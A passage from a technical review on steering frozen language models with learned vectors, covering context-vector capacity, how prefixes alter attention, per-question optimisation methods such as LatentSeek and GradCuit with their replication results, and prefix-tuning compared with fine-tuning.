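|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

In the Llama models, the information gain is nearly the same for both kinds of text, although the lengths differ by a factor of up to 2.2. For a given model, a vector can thus remove a roughly fixed number of bits of uncertainty. The model can reproduce a text exactly if its uncertainty about the text is below that limit, and any uncertainty above the limit remains. Memorised books do not explain the long texts, since fan fiction published after the models' release gave the same maximum of 1,568 tokens.

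In practice, a vector stores far less than its numbers could in principle. A vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, enough to store about 1,931 arbitrary tokens. With book text, the vector increased the number of correctly predicted tokens by 426, or 22 per cent of that maximum. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and sixteen vectors reproduced 7,168 tokens with the same model.

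The scoring was more lenient than in the sentence-recovery tests because Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens each time it predicted the next one. At 99 per cent accuracy, a text of 1,568 tokens may contain about 15 errors, and in free generation a single error can make everything after it wrong. The LSTM almost never produced a correct token after a wrong one.

Capacity depends on more than model size. It was only 128 tokens for Pythia-2.8B, a quarter of the capacity of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why models can differ so much. It proves that almost any function of a text can be computed by one transformer in which a single key-value pair can replace the cache of any earlier passage, and by another in which no shorter cache can replace it.

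Their example is a transformer that counts how often each letter occurs by averaging over all tokens. If one pair replaces a passage of 100 letters, the passage counts as one letter in the average instead of 100, and the counts for the whole text are wrong. A slightly different transformer can read the length of the passage from the stored value and correct the average. The two transformers give identical answers when nothing is compressed. Gelberg and colleagues acknowledge that compression works well in practice, so real models may seldom behave like the worst case.

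### What a prefix does to an attention head

Recovery experiments show which outputs a vector can produce, but not how. A prefix's effect on a single attention head follows from the softmax formula. As before, q is the newest query, sⱼ the score of real token j, aⱼ its attention weight and o the head's output. Let Z be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the real tokens, so aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Z.

Now add one prefix position with key k₀ and value v₀. Its score is s₀ = q·k₀/√d, and the softmax total grows from Z to Z + exp(s₀). The prefix receives the weight

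w = exp(s₀) / (Z + exp(s₀))

and each real token's weight becomes

aⱼ′ = exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(s₀)) = (1 − w) aⱼ

The new output is therefore

o′ = (1 − w) o + w v₀

The prefix takes a share w of the attention and scales down the weights of all the real tokens by the same factor, so a real token that had three times the weight of another still does. The output moves along a straight line from o towards v₀, and the content of the text affects only how far it moves. Petrov and colleagues confirmed on LLaMA that a prefix at the first layer does not change the relative attention among the real tokens.

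Editing the keys of existing tokens, as PPLM does, has no such restriction. If the keys of tokens i and j change by Δkᵢ and Δkⱼ, the ratio of their attention weights is multiplied by exp(q·(Δkᵢ − Δkⱼ)/√d), which can be any positive number. However, such an edit is specific to one text and can't be reused with other texts as a prefix can.

In the three-word example, the two tokens have values (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receive equal attention. If we add a prefix with key 0 and value (−1, 2), all three scores are 0, so the prefix's attention weight w is 1/3 and the output is 2/3 (0.5, 0.5) + 1/3 (−1, 2) = (0, 1). The probability of "atom" rises from 0.274 to 0.422, which is also the limit of what changing the keys alone can achieve, but the two real tokens still receive equal weight.

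A longer prefix has more freedom because the output is a mixture of o and several prefix values, whose weights can vary with the query. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes show little of this variation. The distribution of attention across prefix positions barely changed with the input, so a long prefix behaved much like a single vector. They suggest that each prefix vector has two conflicting roles, attracting attention and setting the direction of the change. In their formulation, the same vector passes through both the key and value matrices. A prefix that stores separate keys and values would not have this conflict.

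The next layer is less constrained, because its inputs have already changed. Suppose the first layer's output for token i is now (1 − wᵢ) oᵢ + wᵢ v₀. The score between tokens i and j in the second layer is a product of two such mixtures and expands into four terms:

- the original score, scaled down,
- a term in which token i's content interacts only with v₀,
- a term in which token j's content interacts only with v₀,
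- a term in which v₀ interacts with itself.

A prefix can therefore change how much attention certain tokens receive in later layers. Unlike fine-tuning, it cannot change the query and key matrices, which determine how a layer matches one token's content against another's.

### Skills that a prefix did and did not teach

To test whether this restriction matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy and a prefix of length one reached 0 per cent. The trained head attends to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

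A prefix did much better at selecting a skill the model already had. Another small transformer was trained on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on it to 90–98 per cent. The attention heads seem to work on all four solutions at once, and the shift from the prefix determines which one the next feed-forward network uses.

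Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix of length 12, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could sort in ascending order and then add one with 93 per cent accuracy, although it had not been trained on that combination. It reached only 1 per cent on a task that required a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

A LoRA update with exactly as many parameters as the prefix learned the counting task with 92 per cent accuracy, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters. Like the prefix, the update left the query and key matrices unchanged; it changed only the feed-forward networks. Fixed attention patterns within a layer therefore cannot fully explain the failure. The prefix also has less influence on how the model processes each token after attention.

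These are all toy models. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to large language models, which are trained on so many tasks that a seemingly new task may be a combination of old ones.

### How a prefix can still approximate any function

The same three researchers then proved what looks like the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that some fixed weights let a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any precision, with only the prefix changing between functions. Petrov writes in the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025) that the original aim was to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit, but the search for a counterexample failed and led to this theorem.

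The construction uses attention to interpolate. Each prefix position has a key that marks a point on the sphere and a value equal to the target function at that point. An input attends most strongly to the nearest points, and the head outputs a weighted average of their values. More points and sharper attention give a closer approximation. Petrov's extension to functions that map T input vectors to T output vectors needs T + 2 attention layers, whatever the precision.

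Both results hold because the construction does not need to change the relative attention among the real tokens. It sets the attention between them to almost zero, so the total weight on the prefix is close to 1. The term with o in the formula for the new output then becomes negligible, and only the prefix values remain. How attention divides among those values depends on the input, and trained prefixes made almost no use of this dependence.

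The theorem also requires weights that nobody would expect ordinary training to produce, and possibly an enormous prefix. For a sphere of dimension m, the proven bound on the prefix length grows as 1/ε^(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error. At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies the bound by about 10¹¹⁴. A much shorter prefix may be enough, since the bound is a sufficient length and not necessarily the minimum.

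Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that special weights are unnecessary. They prove that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that does not change too abruptly, given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt makes the network compute a classical statistical estimate, a weighted average of known values in which nearer examples count more. The size of the prompt vectors, their number and the width of the network trade off against one another. A random network has no learned skills for the prompt to draw on, so all the information about the function comes from the prompt.

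### Forcing an output and teaching a skill

A recovery experiment optimises a vector to reproduce one known text. Teaching a skill requires a vector that gives the right output for inputs that weren't used to optimise it. For example, a vector might make a model that sorts in ascending order write one particular descending list, but the model might still fail to sort the next list in descending order.

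Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a vector can specify any response. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the vector has V entries, and each entry encodes the answer to one possible input token. The model only looks up the relevant entry. It needs no skill of its own, because whoever writes the vector must already know every answer.

This approach needs too much storage for realistic tasks. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a table with an arbitrary one-token answer for every one-token input contains about 2.2 million bits. Storing it would take about 450 vectors at the 4,866 bits that one vector held for Llama-3.1-8B, even if capacity kept growing in proportion to the number of vectors. Inputs of two tokens would need 128,256 times as many. A short context vector can therefore make the model perform a broad task only if the frozen model already has most of the abilities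 the task needs, leaving little for the vector to specify.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit from probability theory. It treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of tasks from its training and uses the context to infer which one it faces. An ideal prompt provides the evidence that most clearly identifies the wanted task. For some tasks no prompt can do this, and only changing the weights will help.

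Suppose a model has learned from two coins, one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and another that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. After a prompt full of heads, the model assigns almost all its probability to the second coin, so it predicts heads with a probability close to 0.8. No sequence of tosses can raise the prediction to 0.95, because every prediction is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8. A learned vector need not correspond to any sequence of tosses, so it may move the prediction outside this range, but then we can no longer use the Bayesian argument to predict what the model will do.

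## Optimising a vector for each query against a reward

A frozen model can get a question wrong even when it has the skills to solve it. Since 2025, researchers have tried to correct such answers by fitting a context vector to a single question, generating the answer and then discarding the vector. PPLM also optimised afresh for every text, token by token, but its attribute models scored topic or tone. The newer methods aim for a correct solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Because that solution is not available during optimisation, they have to optimise a substitute score.

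| Method | Vectors that change | Score | Text generated for each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | One offset after the last layer, the same for every token | Probability of the prompt | None |
| LatentSeek | Last-layer hidden states of the first part of the answer | The model's own rating of its answer | A full answer and its rating |
| LTPO | A soft prompt, usually of 4 to 10 vectors | How concentrated the predictions are at those positions | None |
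| GradCuit | Hidden states of an added sentence at a middle layer | The model's verdict on its final answer | A full answer and a verdict |

### Making the prompt more probable

*SLOT* (2025) uses the simplest score, the probability that the model gives to the prompt. The program adds a vector δ, initially zero, to the last layer's hidden state at every position. It usually takes three gradient steps on δ to make the prompt's tokens more probable, then adds the same δ at every step of the answer. The hidden states do not depend on δ, so the program computes them once, and each update involves only the output matrix. Five updates per question raised the total time for 30 questions from 161 to 174 seconds.

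As the sentence-recovery experiments showed, an offset in this position adds the same amounts to the logits at every step. The gradient indicates which words benefit. If W_w is the output matrix's row for word w and pᵢ(w) is the word's predicted probability at position i, δ first moves along

Σᵢ (W_xᵢ₊₁ − Σ_w pᵢ(w) W_w)

The logits of words that occur in the prompt more often than the model predicted tend to rise. The token that ends a text never occurs inside the prompt, so its row is only subtracted. *SLOT* reports that this token's logit fell the most, which tends to lengthen answers. It also reports that "think" and "reasoning" were among the words whose logits rose most. The prompts in that test asked for reasoning in a set format, so these words may have risen because of the instructions.

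On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, SLOT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5 to 66.2 per cent. The share of answers in the required format also rose, which may account for part of the gain. In 36 further tests of twelve models on three harder benchmarks, accuracy rose in 29, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The largest gain, 13.3 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, amounts to four of its 30 problems. SLOT's score does not depend on whether an answer is right, so it can only help the model follow the question more closely.

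### Why a rating requires a policy gradient

LatentSeek, by Li and colleagues, rates the finished answer. Because the answer consists of discrete tokens, a small change to a hidden state usually leaves the rating the same, so the rating's derivative with respect to the hidden state is zero almost everywhere.

A policy gradient avoids this by differentiating the probabilities of the answers. If z stands for the optimised vectors, x for an answer and R(x) for its reward, the expected reward is Σₓ π(x | z) R(x), which changes smoothly with z. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is

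E[R(x) ∇ log π(x | z)]

The program can estimate this gradient from sampled answers without differentiating R. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). A sampled right answer contributes 1 − p to the estimate and a wrong one contributes 0, so the average contribution is also p(1 − p).

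In practice, LatentSeek takes the most probable token at each step, which Li and colleagues found more accurate than sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The formula's proof assumes random samples, so here the formula is only a rule of thumb.

### LatentSeek step by step

1. The model drafts an answer that includes its reasoning, and the program stores the last-layer hidden state behind each token.
2. The program keeps the states for the first part of the draft, typically 10 or 20 per cent of the tokens.
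3. The same model rates the answer. Four prompts ask whether the final answer is correct, whether the solution understands the problem, whether the calculations are right and whether it reaches a clear conclusion. A weighted average of the verdicts gives a reward R between −1 and 0.
4. If R exceeds a threshold, the program returns the answer.
5. Otherwise it changes each stored state zₜ by η R ∇ log π(xₜ | zₜ), where η is the step size and xₜ is the current token.
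6. The output matrix converts each new state into its most probable token, and the model writes the rest of the answer normally.
7. The program returns to step 3, for at most ten updates.

Because R is never positive, each update makes the current tokens less probable. Suppose the current token has a probability of 0.6, two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, and R is −0.5. The gradients for the three logits are then −0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The more probable alternative gains more, but the update doesn't depend on which alternative would lead to the right answer. The size of R also matters little, because the optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients by their recent size. The rating therefore mainly determines when to stop.

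Changing the beginning of the answer works best because the rest of the answer can then change too. In tests on five models, LatentSeek raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 73.4 to 83.3 per cent when it changed the beginning, but only to 78.2 per cent when it changed tokens starting 40 per cent of the way through.

The edited part of the answer is often garbled. One solution began "Let find this, let'll more understand it" and still reached the correct distance of 230 miles, where the draft had given 197.5. The method chooses each edited token from its own hidden state without considering the new neighbouring tokens, so if the third word changes, the fourth still continues the old sentence. This would garble the text whether or not, as Li and colleagues suggest, the best reasoning path for a language model may differ from human reasoning. After the edited part, the model writes the remaining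 80 or 90 per cent of the answer normally and can solve the problem there. Garbled text makes an answer harder to check, and the hidden vectors are no substitute because people cannot read them directly, as Yu and colleagues point out in their survey.

### Confidence as a reward

LatentSeek has to write and rate a whole answer for every update. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, avoid this with a method called Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO). They add placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt and optimise their embeddings, which makes them a soft prompt. At each placeholder, the program looks at the k most probable next tokens, usually ten, and computes

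C = −(1/k) Σ log P(v)

where the sum runs over those k tokens. The reward is the average of C over all placeholders.

If one token has a probability of 0.99 and nine others share the remaining 0.01, C is 6.1. If ten tokens are equally likely, C is 2.3. However, a high score does not always indicate certainty. A flat distribution over the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3's vocabulary scores 11.8, because even its top ten tokens are very improbable.

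To improve the vectors H, the program adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ, measures the reward R of the result and updates

H ← H + η R ε / σ²

This reward is differentiable almost everywhere, since the set of top tokens changes only when two tokens swap ranks. Ye and colleagues regard it as non-differentiable, so they use a policy gradient, which has the advantage of needing no backward pass.

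With its published settings, LTPO is closer to a random search than to gradient ascent. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, σ starts at 10 and η is 0.01, so with a reward of 5 the first update moves each number in the vectors by about 0.005, while the noise changes it by about 10. After 20 steps, LTPO uses the vectors that achieved the highest reward at any step, which Ye and colleagues found consistently better than using the last ones.

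On five mathematics benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.4 per cent with ordinary prompting, 45.9 with untuned placeholders and 48.7 with LTPO. Those results used settings tuned for each benchmark. With one fixed configuration, LTPO averaged 46.8 per cent and scored slightly below the untuned placeholders on the three large benchmarks. Its average was still higher only because it solved one more problem in each of two 30-problem AIME competitions. These results are weak evidence that the optimisation itself helps.

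LTPO takes 5.7 seconds per GSM8K problem, compared with 49 to 62 for LatentSeek. But its reward measures the model's confidence, and a confident prediction may be wrong. When asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2, the model answered 120 after the search reached a reward of 6.4. The vectors that led to the correct answer, 2220, had a reward of 4.8.

### Letting every later token send gradient back

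In LatentSeek, the gradient for each hidden state comes only from the token produced directly from it. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) lets the whole answer contribute to the gradient. It adds a fixed sentence after the question, "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." It then runs this sentence through the lower half of the model and adds an adjustable offset to the resulting hidden states. The upper layers compute keys and values from these states, and every answer token attends to them.

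The gradient for the vector zᵢ is now a sum over all T tokens of the answer:

Σₜ R ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z, question)

To compute it, the program holds the current answer fixed, runs it through the model and backpropagates from the tokens' log-probabilities to the offset. After each update, the model writes a new answer and then verifies it using only the question and the final answer. The reward is 0 if the model accepts the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The search ends when the model accepts an answer or after ten updates.

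The model conditions each token on the ones before it, so the text can stay readable. One example task was to find an odd number t below 23 such that t + 2 is the inverse of t modulo 23. GradCuit changed the answer from 20 to the correct 17, and its output read normally. LatentSeek changed the answer from 19 to 20, and its output contained the repeated word "that that".

Yu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They asked for answers in two formats, which gives 30 settings in total:

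| Method | Average accuracy over 30 settings |
|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | 57.9% |
| Best of five samples, by the model's own verdict | 60.1% |
| LatentSeek | 60.8% |
| Majority vote among five samples | 62.1% |
| GradCuit | 64.5% |

GradCuit had the best result in 23 of the 30 settings and beat ordinary prompting by 6.6 points on average. Its closest competitor was majority voting, which needs no gradients. Majority voting may have been at a disadvantage, because the program counted equivalent answers as different if they were written differently. GradCuit wrote only 2.4 answers per question on average, but it also needed verifier calls and backward passes, and the sampling methods had no rule for stopping early.

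GradCuit was also less sensitive than LatentSeek to step size. With Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, its accuracy ranged from 51.4 to 53.8 per cent across seven step sizes, compared with 47.6 to 51.8 for LatentSeek. Positions a quarter of the way or halfway up the network generally worked better than the embedding layer, but on GPQA Diamond the difference was only half a point, or about one question.

### How much the gradient contributes

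GradCuit's gain over prompting has several possible sources: the added sentence, the repeated attempts, the verifier and the gradient. Yu and colleagues removed some of these in turn, using one of the two answer formats:

| Version | Average accuracy over 15 settings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 60.5% |
| Added sentence, no updates | 62.0% |
| Added sentence, updates in random directions | 64.2% |
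| Full GradCuit | 66.6% |

The random version still used the verifier to decide when to stop, so it could make up to ten further attempts, while the version without updates had only one. These extra attempts may explain the random version's entire gain of about two points.

On three of the five models, GradCuit with random steps averaged 60.6 per cent and LatentSeek with its reward averaged 60.3, which is a tie given only one run per setting. LatentSeek also ran without the added sentence. The full GradCuit scored 64.0 per cent on the same models, so its gradient steps did better than the random ones.

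However, the gradient updates differ from the random steps in length as well as direction. The reward is −1 at every update, so the gradient simply makes the answer that the verifier has just rejected less likely. A random step has a total length of 0.001, whereas Adam's first step changes almost every number by about 0.001. For ten vectors of 3,000 numbers each, that makes a step of length 0.17, more than 170 times as long. A random walk with steps as long as Adam's would show whether the direction matters.

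LatentSeek's controls also suggest that repeated attempts and a good stopping rule account for much of its gain. Li and colleagues replaced the rating with a constant −1, so the loop never stopped early. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 63.0 per cent, close to the 61.6 of ordinary prompting and far below the 77.2 of self-rewarded LatentSeek. They also tried a perfect checker, which kept the same reward of −1 and the same update rule but stopped the search when the final answer matched the true one. Accuracy averaged 90.2 per cent over two prompts, compared with 80.2 for the self-reward. The perfect checker needs the true answer, so this result only shows how often the search finds it.

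Another control added random noise to the hidden states once and scored 72 per cent, slightly below the 73.4 for prompting alone. Noise by itself therefore did not help, but this control had no second attempt and no rating to select the better answer.

A more informative comparison is with ordinary sampling that uses the same self-reward to choose among many attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to answer in JSON, scored 69.1 per cent on GSM8K without any search. Choosing the best of ten samples by self-reward raised accuracy to 81.6 per cent, and LatentSeek reached 83.7 per cent. Sampling therefore achieved most of the improvement without optimising any vector, although it needed more computation.

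Newer methods extend the approach to images. MILR, for example, searches text and image representations to improve generated pictures. *LatentWeave* (2026), a method for reasoning about images and text, compares optimising latent vectors with choosing among samples, allowing each 96 candidate evaluations with the same verifier. The earlier tests lacked this kind of comparison.

### Why a gain of 28 points became 0.9

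LatentSeek's most striking result is also for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, with a prompt that asks for the final answer in a box. Two later papers repeated the test:

| Test | Prompting alone | LatentSeek | Difference | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.19% | 78.54% | +28.35 | 1,024 |
| Yu and colleagues, in *GradCuit* | 81.7% | 82.6% | +0.9 | 2,048 |
| Ye and colleagues | 76.88% | 53.15% | −23.73 | 4,096 |

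The first two tests used the same prompt wording, and LatentSeek's scores differ by only about four points, but the baseline rose by more than 31. The original test used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The *GradCuit* paper does not report how many it used, but a random subset would hardly shift accuracy by 31 points. The higher token limit may have contributed to the rise, although solutions to such simple problems are usually short.

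Formatting is another likely cause. In the original test with this model, Li and colleagues added a reward for the right format and weighted it three times as heavily as the check on the final answer. If the unsteered model often solved a problem but failed to box the answer, LatentSeek could gain many points without improving the reasoning. The *GradCuit* rerun rewarded only the final answer and found a small gain, which suggests that most of the original 28 points came from a weak baseline.

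Hengli Li was lead author on LatentSeek and also led the GradCuit project, so the GradCuit rerun was not independent. Ye and colleagues worked independently, using the official LatentSeek code. They report 53.15 per cent in one table and 49.89 in another for what appears to be the same test, both far below the original 78.54. With the JSON prompt, however, they got exactly the original 83.70.

Smaller gains were reproduced more closely. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, LatentSeek beat prompting by 7.0 points in the original test, 6.2 in the *GradCuit* rerun and 3.6 in the independent one. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the corresponding gains were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.0 points.

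### When the model misjudges its own answer

Self-reward can fail if the model accepts a wrong answer, which ends the search, or rejects a right one, which the next update may then replace with a wrong one. Li and colleagues checked the model's ratings against the true answers on GSM8K and found that the ratings were correct 82.7 per cent of the time on average. A separately trained reward model raised average accuracy from 61.6 to 64.8 per cent, while self-reward raised it to 77.2 per cent.

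These errors do more harm when the model is already good at the task. Suppose the verifier correctly judges 80 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 drafts are right, it sends back 40 wrong drafts and 10 right ones, so the search can fix far more answers than it can spoil. If 82 are right, it sends back about 14 wrong drafts and 16 right ones, so the search can spoil more answers than it can fix.

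## Learning a prefix once, compared with fine-tuning

Optimising a vector for each question takes several updates per answer, and the program then discards the vector. When thousands of texts share a style or task, one can instead fit a single vector to a dataset, store it and reuse it. The optimisation then happens during training, so generating a text needs no backward passes.

Training a prefix on 22,000 examples for ten rounds takes 220,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, each over a whole text. PPLM with a classifier makes about 41 extra passes for every token it generates, which is equivalent to 41 passes over each finished text. Training therefore takes roughly as much computation as steering 11,000 texts of the same length with PPLM. Beyond that number, the prefix takes less computation overall, because it adds almost none per text. However, a stored vector is a compromise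 between all the training examples and cannot adjust to a particular question.

### How prefix-tuning works

Li and Liang train a prefix on pairs of an input x and a wanted output y. In one of their datasets, x lists facts about a restaurant, such as its name, food and price, and y is a sentence that describes it. With P for the prefix, training maximises

Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

over all output tokens in all pairs. This is the usual objective for fine-tuning, but only P changes. The gradient for a prefix value is still its attention weight times g, as in PPLM, except that it is now a sum over all the tokens that attend to the prefix and over many examples. Changes that help one text and harm another tend to cancel.

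Updating P directly made training unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang therefore compute each row of P from a shorter row of 512 numbers, using a small neural network, and train the short rows and the network together. After training, they save the final P and discard the network.

The often-quoted figure of 0.1 per cent of the parameters counts only the saved prefix and leaves out the network that generates it during training. In GPT-2 medium, one prefix position consists of 49,152 numbers. If the network's last layer maps 512 numbers to these, that layer alone has about 25 million weights, which is about 100 times the size of the finished prefix.

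The prefix's initialisation matters most when there is little data. Random initialisation gave poor and erratic results. Starting from the keys and values that GPT-2 computes for real words worked much better, even with irrelevant words such as "elephant". Words related to the task worked slightly better still.

### What a stored prefix takes up

A prefix has a key and a value for each position at every layer. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so a prefix of 20 positions holds 20 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 983,040 numbers, equal to 0.28 per cent of the model's 345 million weights. Li and Liang's prefixes for describing tables had 250,000 or 500,000 numbers, or about five or ten positions.

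LoRA can be equally small. A rank-10 update to the query and value matrices of the same model has 24 × 2 × 10 × (1,024 + 1,024) numbers, which is again 983,040. At two bytes per number, the options compare as follows:

| Method, for GPT-2 medium | Numbers to store | File size | Extra work when generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 positions | 20,480 | 41 kilobytes | 20 more positions to attend to |
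| Prefix, 20 positions | 983,040 | 2 megabytes | 20 more positions to attend to |
| LoRA, rank 10 | 983,040 | 2 megabytes | None, once merged into the weights |
| Full fine-tuning | 345 million | 690 megabytes | None |

Storing a personal version of the model for each of 1,000 users would take 690 gigabytes with full fine-tuning, but only 2 gigabytes plus one copy of the model with prefixes or LoRA updates.

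### Describing tables and summarising news

Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning and with adapters, small trainable layers that they insert between the frozen ones. They used three datasets: E2E, about restaurants; WebNLG, with facts from encyclopedia categories; and DART, which covers many subjects. In WebNLG, half of the test set comes from five categories that are absent from the training data. The table gives BLEU scores against human descriptions:

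| Method, with GPT-2 medium | Size relative to the model | E2E | WebNLG, seen categories | WebNLG, unseen categories | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Adapters | 3% | 68.9 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Adapters | 0.1% | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| Prefix | 0.1% | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The prefix matched full fine-tuning overall and clearly beat adapters of the same size. Its largest advantage over fine-tuning, nearly 18 points, was on unseen categories. The larger adapters did better still on those categories, so the benefit seems to come from freezing the original weights rather than from the prefix itself. The gap was smaller with GPT-2 large, where fine-tuning scored 43.1 on unseen categories and the prefix scored 47.7.

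Fine-tuning did better than a prefix at summarising news articles. Li and Liang used BART, a model with separate parts for reading and writing, and measured ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human one. Fine-tuning scored 37.25, a prefix with 2 per cent as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1 per cent scored 35.05. They point out that this dataset has more examples and much longer inputs, and that summarising may be a harder task. But when they trained on news and tested on sport, the prefix scored 31.51 and fine-tuning 30.26.

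Prefixes also beat fine-tuning when data was scarce, by an average of 2.9 BLEU points with 50 to 500 training examples, though the gap shrank with more examples. Given 100 examples, the fine-tuned model described a café with an average customer rating as having a low one, while the model with a prefix got it right. Longer prefixes improved results up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling but test results got slightly worse, a sign of overfitting.

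*Improving generalization in large language models by learning prefix subspaces* (Falissard, Guigue and Soulier, 2023) reduces overfitting by training six prefixes at once. Each training example uses a random weighted average of the six, and the final prefix is their unweighted average. The paper tests this on language-understanding tasks with BERT, a model that classifies text instead of generating it. With 500 examples, the method significantly outperformed full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and an ordinary prefix. With 50 to 200 examples, its average gain was larger, but fewer of the differences were significant because the results varied so much between samples of the data.

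Prefix-tuning also worked well with a stronger model. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (Clive, Cao and Rei, 2021) applied it to T5-large, training 1 per cent as many parameters as the model has weights. The prefix scored 51.2 on DART, against 50.7 for full fine-tuning, and 61.7 on WebNLG, against 60.0.

### Why soft prompts are weaker

Soft prompts use the same training objective but enter only at the embedding layer. On E2E, Li and Liang's soft prompts scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, compared with 69.7 for the prefix. The prefix was also much larger, with about 250,000 numbers compared with 10,240 for ten soft-prompt vectors. But doubling the soft prompt to twenty vectors did not help, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

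### Prefixes for an attribute

One can train a prefix for an attribute, such as positive sentiment, by maximising the probability that the frozen model assigns to texts with that attribute. This requires labelled examples instead of an attribute model. The prefix learns everything those examples have in common, which may include more than the attribute.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, examined this problem with film reviews. A prefix trained on positive reviews made GPT-2 continue "The last time I saw" with "this film was as a kid", which is about a film but not positive. Their remedy is to train a second, general prefix on all the reviews, positive and negative. It learns what reviews have in common, and the program subtracts its influence from the logits:

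logits = α × (specific prefix) − (α − 1) × (general prefix)

Suppose the specific prefix gives "film" a logit of 4 and "wonderful" a logit of 3, while the general prefix gives them 4 and 1. With α = 2, "film" stays at 4 and "wonderful" rises to 5, so "wonderful" becomes more probable than "film". The formula is geometric-mean fusion with an exponent above 1, which moves the result away from the general prefix's distribution instead of towards it. Because this can promote very unlikely words, Ma and colleagues first remove all tokens that are improbable under the specific prefix.

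They also tested contrastive prefixes, an existing method that trains the prefixes for related attributes together to make use of the relations between them. For sentiment, the results were:

| Method | Texts with the right sentiment, by classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 medium | 52.9% | 68.5 |
| Plain prefix | 71.9% | 21.8 |
| Contrastive prefix | 78.7% | 23.1 |
| Focused prefix | 80.3% | 20.5 |
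| Focused and contrastive prefix | 88.95% | 22.7 |
| Plain prefix, subtracting unsteered GPT-2 | 67.9% | 22.4 |

The last row shows that subtraction helps only with the right reference. Unsteered GPT-2 has not learned the patterns common to film reviews, so subtracting its logits does not remove them. The method made much less difference for news topics, where a plain prefix reached 84.8 per cent and the best variant 86.7.

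Generating with a plain prefix took 1.3 seconds per sample, the same as unsteered GPT-2. The focused version took 2.5 seconds because it runs the model twice for every token. GeDi, which adjusts the next-token probabilities with a separate classifier, reached 97.3 per cent on sentiment, but its perplexity was 127.

### A space of prefixes

A single prefix represents an attribute as one point, although positive texts differ greatly from each other. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) introduces a method called PriorControl, which represents an attribute as a whole distribution of prefixes. It works in three stages:

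1. An encoder turns each training sentence into a point, and a small network turns the point into a prefix. Training adjusts both until the frozen model reproduces the sentence from its prefix.
2. A normalising flow, a network whose computation can run backwards, maps these points into a second space. Training makes the points for each attribute form a Gaussian there, a simple bell-shaped cloud.
3. To write a positive text, the program draws a point from the Gaussian for positive sentiment, maps it back through the flow and turns it into a prefix.

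The second space is useful because the original clouds have irregular shapes. If a cloud is crescent-shaped, the midpoint between its two tips lies outside it, and a prefix from there may not produce the attribute. In a Gaussian cloud, averages stay near the centre. The program can also strengthen an attribute by moving slightly past the centre of its cloud, away from the opposite attribute.

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity | Distinct words |
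|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 80.0% | 70.6% | 63.2 | 31.1% |
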